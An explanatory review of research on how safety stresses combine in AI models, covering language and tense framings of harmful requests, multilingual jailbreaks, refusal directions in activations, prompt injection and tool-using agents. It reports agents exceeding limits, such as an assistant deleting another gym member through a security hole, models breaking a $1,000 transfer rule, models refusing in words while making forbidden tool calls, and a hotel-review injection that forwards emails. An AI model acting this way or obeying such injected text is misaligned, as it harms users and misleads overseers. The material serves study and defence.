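Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, asked whether language and tense create "super-additive" risks. They wrote 60 harmful requests about threats in Nigeria, such as local fraud schemes and homemade guns, and had native speakers draft them in Hausa as well as English. They used four time framings for each request in each language. The present-tense version might ask how to cheat in a supervised exam, the past-tense version how students did it five years ago, and the future-tense version how they will do it in ten years. The fourth framing, "temporal displacement", mixed past and future in one convoluted question. Three models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, answered all eight versions of each request, for a total of 1,440 answers.

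GPT-5.1 responded safely to 61.7% of the requests when they were in English and the present tense. Changing only the language to Hausa lowered this to 30.0%, and changing only the tense to the past lowered it to 16.7%. For both changes together, the additive prediction is 30.0 + 16.7 − 61.7, or −15%. The multiplicative prediction is about 8%, and the log-odds prediction is about 5%. The observed rate was 15.0%, higher than all three predictions.

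Hausa lowered GPT-5.1's score by nearly 32 points in the present tense but by under 2 points, or one request in 60, in the past tense, which had already got most of the requests through on its own. Said and Sani describe this result as destructive compounding, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects.

Gemini 3 Pro's result under temporal displacement looks more like amplification. The model responded safely to 26.7% of the ordinary English requests, 33.3% in Hausa, and 25.0% in English with the convoluted framing. Neither change had much effect alone, and Hausa slightly raised the safe rate. For the two combined, the additive prediction is about 32% and the other two predictions are about 31%, but Gemini responded safely to only 13.3%.

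The table compares each Hausa combination with its additive prediction, with English and the present tense as the baseline. The last column gives the standard error, which is how much each interaction would typically vary by chance, assuming the four rates used to calculate it are independent.

| Model | Framing | Predicted safe rate | Observed safe rate | Interaction (points) | Standard error (points) |
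| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | Past | −15.0% | 15.0% | +30.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | Future | 31.7% | 56.7% | +25.0 | 12.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | Displacement | 8.3% | 21.7% | +13.3 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Past | 15.0% | 16.7% | +1.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Future | 48.3% | 48.3% | 0.0 | 12.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Displacement | 31.7% | 13.3% | −18.3 | 11.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Past | 23.3% | 21.7% | −1.7 | 11.5 |
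| Claude 4.5 Opus | Future | 65.0% | 76.7% | +11.7 | 12.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Displacement | 45.0% | 31.7% | −13.3 | 12.5 |

The standard error is large because four uncertain rates go into each interaction, and their uncertainties add up:

standard error = √(sum of p(1 − p)/60 over the four combinations)

By the usual rule of thumb, an interaction stands out from noise if it is at least about two standard errors from zero. GPT-5.1's overlap is 2.8 standard errors from zero in the past tense and 2.0 in the future tense. Gemini's apparent amplification is only 1.7 standard errors from zero, and the other six interactions are well within the range of chance.

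Even the strongest result, GPT-5.1's interaction in the past tense, needs some caution. If there were no interaction, chance would produce one this large about 0.6% of the time. With nine interactions, there are more chances for one to be large by luck, and the simplest correction multiplies 0.6% by nine, giving about 5%. GPT-5.1's two overlaps also share the same present-tense rates, so a present-tense score in Hausa that was low by chance would inflate both. On the log-odds scale, the past-tense overlap shrinks to 1.9 standard errors.

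The true standard errors are probably smaller than these, however, because the same 60 requests recur in every combination. If a request's results in any two combinations have a correlation of r, the standard error is multiplied by roughly √(1 − r). A correlation of 0.5 would reduce 11 points to about 8, and Gemini's amplification would then be 2.4 standard errors from zero. The published tables give totals and not the result for each request, so r can't be calculated from them.

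The grading adds another source of error. An automated judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, disagreed with human experts on 36 of 270 answers, including 26 that it passed but the experts considered harmful. It also rated Gemini 3 Pro more leniently than a second judge did. If the judge were equally lenient in every combination of stresses, the effect would cancel out of the additive interaction, but extra leniency towards, say, convoluted questions in Hausa would not.

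A larger test gives a much more precise estimate. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) split 190 harmful requests into the instruction ("write a script") and the harmful content ("exploit vulnerabilities"). They wrote each part in English, Chinese or Spanish, which gave nine combinations. In the main analysis of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, they tested eight interactions in the refusal rate. Only one remained significant after correction for the 46 tests they ran. It was an overlap in DeepSeek, whose refusal rate with both parts in Spanish was 4.7 points higher than the additive prediction (95% interval about 2 to 8 points). A comparable interval for one of Said and Sani's interactions would be about 43 points wide, assuming independence.

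Interactions also seem to differ from model to model. *SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a single safety-relevant fact changed an agent's choice of action, while varying whether the prompt presented that action as a checkpoint decision and whether the agent could choose an alternative. The interaction between these two factors varied in size and direction across six models.

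### Floors, ceilings and worst combinations

The additive prediction for GPT-5.1 was a safe rate of −15%, which is impossible. Even if the model had failed on all 60 requests in Hausa and the past tense, the interaction would have been +15 points and would have counted as overlap. This is a floor effect, which occurs when one stress has already pushed the safe rate so low that another can barely lower it further. The log-odds scale avoids impossible predictions, but it doesn't remove the floor effect. On that scale, the predicted safe rate was 5%, or 3 requests out of 60, so amplification could have lowered that count by at most three. The result is some evidence of overlap, but a test like this had almost no chance of finding amplification.

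Said and Sani noticed a floor effect in Gemini 3 Pro, which started from a safe rate of only 26.7%. A very safe model can show the reverse, a ceiling effect. GPT-5.4-mini, which Zhou and colleagues added as an extension, refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of requests in all nine combinations. Mixing languages may have no effect on this model, or it may just as well use up some of a wide margin without producing failures, like the first stress in the hidden-margin table. Refusal rates alone can't distinguish the two, and a harder set of requests would be needed.

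*Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) reports a similar pattern in ordinary performance. Non-native English combined with typing errors always hurt performance more than either did alone. On tasks with a fixed answer, the combined loss was often smaller than the sum of the separate losses, possibly because both disturbances spoilt some of the same answers. On open-ended tasks, it was sometimes larger than the sum.

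A rate of zero can be even more misleading. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, tested agents on legitimate tasks and varied, among other things, whether the agent could still see its limits and whether a forbidden action was available, pooling 300 runs for each combination. When the action was available, agents broke their limits in 9.3% of runs if they could see the limits and in 55% if they couldn't. When the action was unavailable, the rate was 0% either way. The additive interaction is therefore 45.7 points, which the paper calls strongly super-additive.

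But the study's design guaranteed the zeros. It counted only actions that took effect, so an agent with no forbidden action to take could not fail. An agent that had lost sight of its limits may have had no safety margin left, and the test would still have recorded 0%. The log-odds prediction can't be calculated here, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The rise from 9.3% to 55% when the agents lost sight of their limits shows that one stress had a large effect, but it isn't evidence that two stresses amplify each other.

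The worst combination in a study often gets the headline, but it is weak evidence about whether the stresses interact. Two harmful stresses will normally do more harm together than either does alone, even when the total is exactly what adding their separate effects predicts. The lowest of many scores is also likely to be partly due to chance. Said and Sani emphasise a ninefold gap between their safest result, 76.7% for Claude in Hausa and the future tense, and their least safe, 8.3% for Gemini in English and the past tense. This gap includes differences between the two models as well as the effects of language and tense. The least safe result was also in English, the more familiar language. In the past tense, Gemini was safer in Hausa than in English, by almost exactly as much as the additive prediction implies.

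### Format, persona and urgency in code generation

Prompts in commercial software often combine several demands. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) varied three of them: output format (none specified, JSON or XML), persona (none, a generic developer or a senior developer with 15 years' experience) and pressure (neutral wording, a statement that the task was important or an emergency in which jobs were at risk). Five OpenAI models each attempted 164 Python problems under all 27 combinations. The study measured whether the code was correct, not whether the models behaved safely, but it addresses the same question of how effects combine.

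The researchers extended the additive prediction to three factors:

interaction = observed − (baseline + format effect + persona effect + urgency effect)

Eight of the 27 conditions combine all three demands. GPT-4o-mini scored below the prediction in all eight, by an average of 7.6 points, and GPT-4o scored an average of 4.2 points below. The newer GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini scored slightly above their predictions, by 1.3 and 1.7 points. Jadhav and colleagues conclude that combined demands hurt the GPT-4o family's performance by more than the sum of their separate effects, and that this vulnerability depends on model family, not model size.

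GPT-4o-mini showed the largest interaction, with JSON, the senior persona and moderate urgency combined. It scored 73.2%, 12.2 points below the predicted 85.4%, but it solved only one fewer of the 164 problems than it did at baseline, where it faced no demands and scored 73.8%. Its average across all eight triple combinations was 78.4%, higher than the baseline. The lowest of its 27 scores, 70.1%, didn't come from a triple combination, and the paper's figures imply that it came from the generic persona alone.

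JSON alone raised the score to 79.3%, and the emergency message alone raised it to 82.9%. The prediction added such gains together, but the actual combined gain was smaller than their sum. This is still an interaction worth knowing about, but "degradation" is a misleading name for it.

The baseline also matters more than it may seem to. Each effect is a score minus the baseline, so the formula reduces to

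interaction = observed − format score − persona score − urgency score + 2 × baseline

If the baseline score is one point too low by chance, all eight interactions come out two points too negative, so they are not eight independent pieces of evidence. For GPT-4o-mini, the average interaction would be zero if the baseline were 3.8 points higher, which is about six more problems solved. The standard error of that baseline alone is 3.4 points.

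The significance tests don't remove this doubt, because they compare pairs of conditions rather than testing the interaction. For GPT-4o-mini, the clearest result (p = 0.004) comes from comparing the best single demand with the worst triple combination. Choosing the two extremes after seeing the scores makes a large difference likely. Comparing JSON alone with the same triple combination gave a weaker result (p = 0.076). A direct test would be to resample the problems, recalculate the interaction each time and count how often it crossed zero.

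The fifth model, o3-mini, shows a ceiling effect. It scored 59.8% with no demands and between 77% and 92% in every other condition. Each demand alone raised its score by 20 to 30 points, so the additive prediction for three would be at least about 120%. Jadhav and colleagues sensibly left it out of the interaction analysis. They attribute the pattern to the model's hidden reasoning, though the low baseline may also partly reflect trouble extracting code from free-form answers.

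The paper's practical advice is to test the complete prompt that a product will use, and this holds whether or not the combined effect is called "super-additive". Separate tests of JSON, the senior persona and moderate urgency on GPT-4o-mini would have led a tester to expect about 85% of the problems to pass with all three together, on either the additive or the log-odds scale, but 73% did.

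## Unfamiliar inputs combined with deliberate attacks

A distribution shift can use up part of a system's safety margin without causing any failures, which leaves an attacker less to overcome. Tests on image classifiers fit this account well, but language models vary more. An unfamiliar language makes some refuse less often, while others refuse more often or don't understand the request.

### Distance to the boundary

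A linear classifier takes an input as a list of numbers, multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the total is above a threshold it gives one answer, such as "refuse", and otherwise it gives the other. Picture each input as a point in space. The points whose total equals the threshold form a flat boundary, and the distance of an input x from it is

distance = (w · x − threshold) / ‖w‖

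where w · x is the total and ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights, w.

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request that is 2.0 from the boundary where it would start to comply. An attacker who can move the request by 1.5 fails even when moving it straight toward the boundary. A shift of 0.8 in the same direction, perhaps from an unusual dialect, is also too small to cross it alone. Together they move the request by 2.3, so the model complies. Both stresses use up the same margin of 2.0, as in the hidden-margin model, and neither makes the other stronger.

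A shift's effect on the margin depends on its direction as well as its size. The shift reduces the margin by its size multiplied by cos θ, where θ is the angle between the shift and the shortest route to the boundary. After an attack of 1.5, a shift of 0.8 causes a failure only if 0.8 × cos θ exceeds the remaining margin of 0.5, which requires an angle below about 51 degrees. A shift parallel to the boundary leaves the margin unchanged, however large it is, which is one reason some combinations do no extra harm. A shift away from the boundary widens the margin.

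In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly parallel to any given boundary. If the input has 1,000 numbers, a random shift of 0.8 typically moves it only about 0.8/√1,000, or 0.025, towards or away from the boundary. Attackers choose the direction, so a shift of the same size can move the input much further towards the boundary. Natural shifts, such as fog or a foreign language, are somewhere in between because they change many inputs in a similar way.

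Neural networks have curved boundaries, so all this is an approximation. A shift that starts parallel to the boundary can still end up closer to it where the boundary bends.

### Attacks on shifted pictures

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 image classifiers, most of them trained to resist attacks. They used 23 input shifts, including fog, blur and pictures from other collections, and six types of attack not used in the classifiers' training. Robustness here means the share of pictures that a classifier labels correctly under attack.

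On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, average robustness fell by 18 percentage points when attacks were limited in how much they could change any one pixel, and by 31 points when the limit was on the total change. On ImageNet, with the per-pixel limit, it fell by 24 points.

Each of these figures averages two tests, only one of which combines shifted pictures with an attack. Robustness fell by 18, 20 and 27 points when the researchers used a familiar attack on shifted pictures, and by 18, 42 and 22 points when they used unfamiliar attacks on ordinary pictures. Most of the 31-point loss therefore came from the unfamiliar attacks.

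The benchmark also allows a test for interaction. These are the results for the classifier with the highest robustness on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures:

| Pictures | Correct without attack | Correct under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 70.8% |
| Shifted | 76.0% | 44.5% |

Adding the separate accuracy losses from shift and attack predicts about 54% accuracy when the two are combined, so the observed 44.5% looks like amplification. Adding the losses in log-odds predicts about 36%, which makes the same result look like overlap. Counting only the pictures that the classifier got right before the attack is more informative. The attack made the classifier get 24% of these wrong when the pictures were ordinary and 41% when they were shifted. This is the expected geometric result if a shift leaves many pictures on the correct side of the decision boundary but closer to it.

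A much weaker classifier got 43.3% of ordinary pictures right under attack. If the effects of the attack and the unfamiliar pictures simply added together, its accuracy under both would have been 25.0%, and the observed figure was 25.4%. The apparent amplification disappeared, as the hidden-margin model predicts for a fragile system.

A model can also cope well with shifted inputs but fail to resist attacks. One classifier trained on corrupted pictures correctly labelled 83.5% of shifted pictures, but only 0.5% of them under attack.

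Robustness on ordinary pictures predicted robustness on shifted ones surprisingly well. For CIFAR-10 with the per-pixel limit, the line for corruptions such as fog and blur was

robustness on corrupted pictures = 0.79 × robustness on ordinary pictures − 4.2

and it accounted for 98% of the variation between classifiers. A classifier that scores 60% on ordinary pictures should score about 43% on corrupted ones. For pictures from other collections the slope was 0.64, and the same classifier should score about 32%. Because both slopes are below 1, only part of any improvement on ordinary pictures carries over.

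The prediction was weaker for noise, fog and contrast, and weaker still when the researchers excluded the poorer classifiers. The exceptions were therefore mostly good classifiers, the ones people would want to use. One lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9. For attacks that recoloured or distorted a picture instead of changing each pixel by a limited amount, the line accounted for only 62% of the variation.

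*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) adds a case without attackers, in which the mix of labels from each data source changes between training and use. Across five training runs that differed only in random seed, the score on unshifted data did not reliably predict the score on shifted data, but the degree of shift predicted it linearly. Such runs probably have similar scores on unshifted data, so the first result is weak evidence against the trend among 706 varied classifiers. The practical advice is to measure a model at several degrees of shift and fit a line.

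### From a mild shift to a stronger one

A straight line can be a poor guide, however. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, added noise to pictures of handwritten digits in ten equal steps. They trained models on clean pictures and pictures with the faintest noise, using standard training and more than 20 methods, including CAD and Mixup, designed to help models cope with shifts. For each method shown, the table gives the average accuracy of the three models that did best at the fourth step.

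| Network and training | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small, standard | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% |
| Small, CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| Small, Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| Large (ResNet-50), standard | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |

Someone who tested only at step 4 would choose the large network, but two steps later it was worse than both of the small networks with special training. Its losses also accelerated, from 13 points in one step to 29 in the next.

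The researchers found that a model with standard training relied on small local details, which work well until noise destroys them. A CAD model relied more on the overall shape of the digit. Training on strongly shifted pictures sometimes protected a model against every milder shift, but in other cases helped little or made the model worse on mild shifts.

### Why refusal may not carry over to another language

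Research on how unfamiliar inputs affect a model's refusal of harmful requests has focused most on unfamiliar languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, describes an early test in which harmful requests translated into languages with little training data got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for widely used languages.

Most examples in refusal training are in English. A model can learn to refuse them by responding either to the harm in them or to English phrases that often accompany it, and both give the same results in English. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found signs of reliance on such phrases in GPT-5.2, which refused 169 harmless prompts in English, many of them mentioning race or ethnicity, and none in Swahili.

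Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested transfer between languages more directly. They took two Llama models that other developers had modified to stop refusing requests and retrained them to refuse. After training in English only, the 70-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 0.05% of harmful requests in English but 19.8% in Slovenian. Training in 12 European languages reduced the Slovenian figure to 1.5%.

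The 8-billion-parameter model did not follow this pattern. Across six less-resourced languages, such as Latvian and Slovak, it gave harmful answers to 3.3% of requests after English-only training and 6.0% after training in all 12 languages. The multilingual training also used 12 times as many examples, so the larger model may have benefited partly from the extra data. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) supports including other languages. It concludes that safety data from high-resource languages is useful but doesn't reliably improve safety in other languages without some examples in them.

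### Recognising harm and acting on it

When a model complies with a harmful request in Amharic, it may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm and still not refused. The answer looks the same either way, so researchers examine the model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent a prompt inside it. They average the activations for harmful prompts and for harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other. This gives a direction, and they use a prompt's position along it as a harmfulness score.

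Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three open models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Amharic, Khmer and Yoruba. They refused 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages.

The researchers calculated the direction from ten high-resource languages. Removing it from the activations almost eliminated refusal in Qwen and reduced it below 15% in Gemma and Llama, so refusal depended on something along that direction. They then scored prompts in the other languages. In most of them, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, including in some languages where the model rarely refused.

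The information about harm was therefore still present, but harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages, often below the level associated with refusal. Translation had moved the prompts towards the boundary. Adding the direction back restored many refusals, but prompts in low-resource languages needed more of it.

Adding the direction to every prompt could also make a model refuse harmless requests. The repair therefore uses a small classifier that identifies harmful prompts, then adds the direction for those and removes it for the rest. The table gives the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, in percentage points, averaged over the six low-resource languages.

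| Model | No repair | Classifier using high-resource languages | With 64 examples from the target language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

The repair made Llama worse until the researchers added examples from the target language. The remaining failures also had different causes in each model. In Gemma, 94% were harmful prompts that the classifier had labelled harmless. In Qwen, 68% were prompts the classifier had labelled correctly, but the model complied even with the direction added. Better calibration could fix most of Gemma's failures but not most of Qwen's. The repair also needs access to activations, so users of a closed commercial model can't apply it.

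Two other studies found much weaker signals. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) measured how far harm in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili moved the activations along the English direction, as a percentage of the movement in English. For literal translations, the figure was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language, and 27% in the other, Swahili in Llama. In six combinations it was negative, meaning that harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones.

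The paper concludes that the models represent the harmful concepts but don't connect them to refusal. Its main evidence is that literal translations and culturally adapted versions of the same questions moved the activations in almost the same direction. But two versions of the same question would probably do that even if the models didn't represent harm, so this doesn't establish that they do.

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) found that Qwen2.5-14B's internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts overlapped heavily in Bashkir and Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction reduced compliance with harmful requests from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. In Belarusian, which is closely related to Russian, compliance fell from about 24% to 1%.

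The disagreement may come partly from which layers the researchers examined. A model processes a prompt in successive layers, each with its own activations. Ivanova extracted the English direction at layer 30, but the Bashkir direction matched it best at about layers 35 to 40 and the Tajik one at about 20 to 25. Oppong and colleagues reported their main figures for layer 16 in every model, while Aziz and colleagues chose the layer where removing the direction had the most effect. Groups can also overlap overall and still be easy to separate along one well-chosen direction. I expect both kinds of failure to occur, with recognition more doubtful in the languages a model knows least.

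### When a refusal margin stays constant

Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Semantic Fibers and Cross-Gram Interference*, worked out when a change of wording or language leaves the refusal margin untouched. They treat refusal as a linear classifier that reads the activations h at one layer along a direction u. For a request and its translation,

change in margin = u · (h of the translation − h of the original)

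The threshold cancels out, so the margin stays constant exactly when u is at right angles to every change that rewording or translation makes to the activations. A translation can change a request's activations a lot without changing the margin if, as in the earlier case, the shift is parallel to the safeguard's boundary.

A model's decision can stay the same even when its safety margin shrinks. If translating a request reduces the margin from 2.0 to 1.2, the model still refuses, but an attack of size 1.5 that failed on the original request now succeeds on the translated one.

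Developers' options for dealing with a changing margin depend on how the model represents harm and language. If it represents them mostly along different directions, developers can make the safeguard read a direction that language doesn't affect. If the harm signal lies entirely within the directions that language changes, no linear safeguard can separate the two, and developers have to change the model's representations. In other cases, a separating direction exists but carries so little of the harm signal that amplifying the signal also amplifies the noise.

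Ahnouch and Elaachak built an artificial example of each case, and all three had identical scores before repair. Repair reduced the unwanted changes in margin by 71% where separation was easy, by 13% where separation required heavy amplification, and not at all where it was impossible. A developer could not have predicted these differences from failure rates alone.

The one test on a real model used a multilingual sentence encoder and 300 professionally translated sentences. The exact solution made results worse on new sentences. A milder version reduced the changes by 7% in the languages used to build it and by 13% in three others. The encoder scored how well sentences matched a harmless query, so the test provides little evidence of how well such repairs would work on refusal.

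### Models that refuse more in an unfamiliar language

The language gap has largely closed in some recent models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older multilingual test, MultiJail, on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. For every model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the rate of unsafe answers in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese was within 1 percentage point of the rate in high-resource languages. But those three languages have tens of millions of speakers each, so the result may not extend to the least-resourced languages, such as Bashkir, which has about one million.

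Some models are safer outside English. Zhang and colleagues found that jailbreaks of Grok succeeded most often in English and least often in Bengali. They read 300 pairs of answers from models with this pattern and confirmed that the models complied in detail in English and refused briefly in the other languages. They also checked whether the models had failed to understand the requests, and the jailbreak success rate in English was still 6 to 9 points higher than in any low-resource language.

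In other cases, the model's poor comprehension does explain the result. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that the failure rate of Aya 101, an open model, was 35 points lower in Yoruba than in English, but its comprehension score in Yoruba was only 0.28. GPT-4o Mini instead failed more often in Yoruba (41%) than in English (18%).

Models can also refuse indiscriminately in an unfamiliar language. In the tests by Aziz and colleagues, Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 39.8% of harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them. *HealMed* (2026) found a much smaller effect in GPT-4o, which declined none of 400 medical questions in English but 6 in Swahili and 8 in Zulu.

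### Jailbreaks in translation

An attack in an unfamiliar language works only if the model understands enough of it. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) found that simply translating a harmful request no longer got past the safeguards of the models it tested, but spreading a request over several messages did. This multi-message attack succeeded 53% to 84% of the time in English, depending on the model, and 22% to 58% of the time in isiXhosa and isiZulu. When human translators replaced machine translation, success rose by 28.6% in isiXhosa and 30.6% in isiZulu. Poor machine translation had weakened the attack, so the earlier results overstated the models' safety.

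*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested open models in 60 languages with and without jailbreaks. Translation alone raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 13.7% for Olmo-3.1-32B but lowered it from 13.0% to 5.3% for Llama-3.3-70B.

The researchers then added jailbreaks to the culturally adapted requests. Apertus-v1.5-8B's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.8% to 24.6%, although it had given none to the original English requests. The rate for Gemma-4-31B, which had looked no safer than Apertus without jailbreaks, went from 2.5% to 2.0%, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B stayed at about 0.1% or less. Determining how much the unfamiliar languages contributed to Apertus's failures would also require the success rate of the same jailbreaks in English.

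## What changes when a model is given tools

A model with tools can carry out a harmful request instead of only writing about it, so its actions have to be safe as well as its text. Tools also expose the model to text written by strangers and spread a task over more steps. Experiments from 2026 gave models the same harmful requests with and without tools. The models refused less often with tools, but the drop ranged from about 2 to 84 percentage points.

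### What a tool adds

A model calls a tool by writing text. The developer gives the model a list of functions, and the model writes the name of one with its arguments, such as a recipient and an amount. Software around the model runs the function and adds the result to the conversation. The model reads the result and either calls another tool or gives its final answer.

The action has already happened by the time anyone reads that answer. In a news article for the Swiss university EPFL, Petersen describes an Australian assistant whose user wanted a place in a full gym class. The assistant found a security hole in the booking system and deleted another member from the waiting list. The user hadn't asked for anything harmful, so training the model to refuse harmful requests would hardly have helped.

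A task with tools also takes more steps, and each one is another chance to go wrong.

Tools that fetch information also allow prompt injection on a new scale. Prompt injection is an attack that slips instructions into the text a model reads. In the direct form, the attacker is the user, and the attack overlaps with jailbreaking. In the indirect form, the attacker leaves the instructions where the model will find them, such as on a web page or in an email. *ASTRA* (Hazan, Mathov and colleagues, 2025), a test of agents described below, included a search tool that returned malicious instructions among its results.

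Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise a hotel's reviews, and one review contains text telling assistants to forward the reader's latest emails to a certain address. The model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the review as a single sequence of tokens, and nothing in it reliably marks the review as information rather than instructions. If the model treats that text as an instruction and has an email tool, it sends the emails. An attacker can therefore exploit an innocent request without having access to the assistant.

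The danger depends on the combination of tools. An assistant that can read reviews but can't send anything out can at worst mislead its user. If it can send emails but never reads anything from strangers, a stranger can't manipulate it. With both tools, a stranger can make it leak the emails. Since neither tool allows that alone, the two stresses interact rather than just using up the same margin.

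### A $1,000 limit, with and without tools

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested whether having a tool makes a model less likely to follow a rule. They simulated a bank that prohibited single transfers above $1,000 and splitting a larger sum to get round the limit.

Two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, ran in three settings. In one, the model had no tools and could only write text. In the "Soft World", it had a transfer tool, and forbidden transfers went through. In the "Hard World", it had the same tool, but the software blocked forbidden transfers.

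There were five kinds of prompt: a plain baseline, prompts that described the transfer ambiguously (for example, as an internal adjustment), prompts that required arithmetic first, prompts that claimed administrative authority, and prompts that described an emergency. None was a jailbreak. Running 50 prompts of each kind on two models in three settings gave 1,500 runs.

| Prompt | Llama: violating advice, no tools | Llama: violations with tools | Mistral: violating advice, no tools | Mistral: violations with tools |
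| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Ambiguous | 0% | 85% | 0% | 76% |
| Complex | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

Without tools, Llama never gave advice that broke the rule. With tools, it broke the limit or tried to in 63% of baseline runs and 85% of ambiguous ones. According to the paper's abstract, both models complied perfectly in text, but Mistral's results don't support that.

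Pressure didn't always make things worse. Llama violated the limit far less often in emergencies than at baseline, and the paper doesn't explain why.

Mistral violated the limit 76% of the time when it had both tools and an ambiguous prompt. It committed no violations with tools and a plain prompt, and gave no violating advice with an ambiguous prompt and no tools. These results are weaker evidence of strong amplification than they appear, because without a transfer tool the model's rate of forbidden transfers was zero by design. *The Missing Boundary* had the same problem, since agents scored 0% whenever the forbidden action was unavailable. The text column is still somewhat informative, because the model could have given bad advice, but advising a transfer and making one are different failures.

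The experiment also covers only one kind of task and two models, from 2023 and 2024. It shows that these models' good answers in text were a poor guide to how they would use a transfer tool. It doesn't show how large the effect is in newer models, or which part of the change in setting caused it.

### Attempted and completed violations

Attempted violations include those that a safeguard blocks, while completed violations are only those that take effect. Blocked attempts do no damage, so someone who counts only damage may think the model is safe when it was the safeguard that prevented the harm.

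For Llama's complex prompts, Yu and colleagues report attempted violations in 82% of cases and completed violations in 41%. They conclude that measuring only outcomes underestimates the risk. The principle is sound, but these figures may not show how large the underestimate is.

A rate of 41% is impossible in 50 runs, because each run is worth 2 percentage points. It does fit 41 completed violations in 100 runs pooled from the two worlds, and half of those runs blocked every forbidden transfer. If Llama attempted 41 violations in each world and all those in the Soft World went through, the rates would be exactly 82% for attempted violations and 41% for completed ones. The gap would then come from the researchers' decision to block forbidden transfers in half the runs.

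The Soft World and the Hard World were also separate runs. The researchers turned off random sampling, and the worlds were identical until the model's first forbidden call, so the same prompt should have produced the same first call in both. But in the paper's example, an agent asked to move $2,000 made two transfers of $1,000 in the Soft World and tried to send the whole sum in the Hard World. Something besides the blocking apparently differed.

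*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) gives a cleaner measurement, because its software recorded each forbidden tool call before any blocking took place. The study tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, as assistants in six regulated fields such as medicine and finance. With a neutral system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), blocking changed the rate of attempted forbidden calls by at most 4.5 percentage points in any model, which could be due to chance. The test could have missed a real change smaller than about 10 points. Blocking did reduce leaks of private data in all six models, by 6 to 31 points, so it widened the safety margin of the system as a whole even though it had no detectable effect on the model's own margin.

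In one run with enforcement switched on, Claude recognised a jailbreak and decided not to go along with it, but then reasoned that the tools' access controls could determine what was allowed. It then requested four production secrets, including a database password, and seemed to count on being blocked. The controls did block it, but no other safeguard remained.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

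Cartagena and Teixeira's main finding is that a model can refuse in words while doing what it says it won't do. In one case, a model called tools to query clinical data and export a document with forbidden settings, then answered that it had to follow data protection protocols.

How often a model refused in text but still made a forbidden call depended heavily on the model and its instructions. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in text 266 times, and in 211 of those runs (79%) it also made a forbidden call. For Claude the share was 7%. When the system prompt instead told models to check that each action was authorised, 219 such cases remained across the six models.

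Some of these refusals may be less contradictory than they look. The researchers scored the first message after the tool calls ended, so a model that opened the records, saw what they were and declined to pass them on would count among them. Opening the records would still be a violation, but a milder one than handing over the data.

The system prompt also changed the rate of forbidden calls. GPT-5.2 avoided them in 31% of runs with neutral instructions, 73% with the safety instructions and 16% with encouragement to use tools. Claude's figures were 80%, 95% and 74%. Much of Claude's lead came from using tools less, since it made no calls in 74% of neutral runs. In neutral runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

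A model's total safe rate can be misleading. Encouraging DeepSeek V3.2 to use tools raised its safe rate from 21% to 50%, but mainly because the model responded by calling fewer tools.

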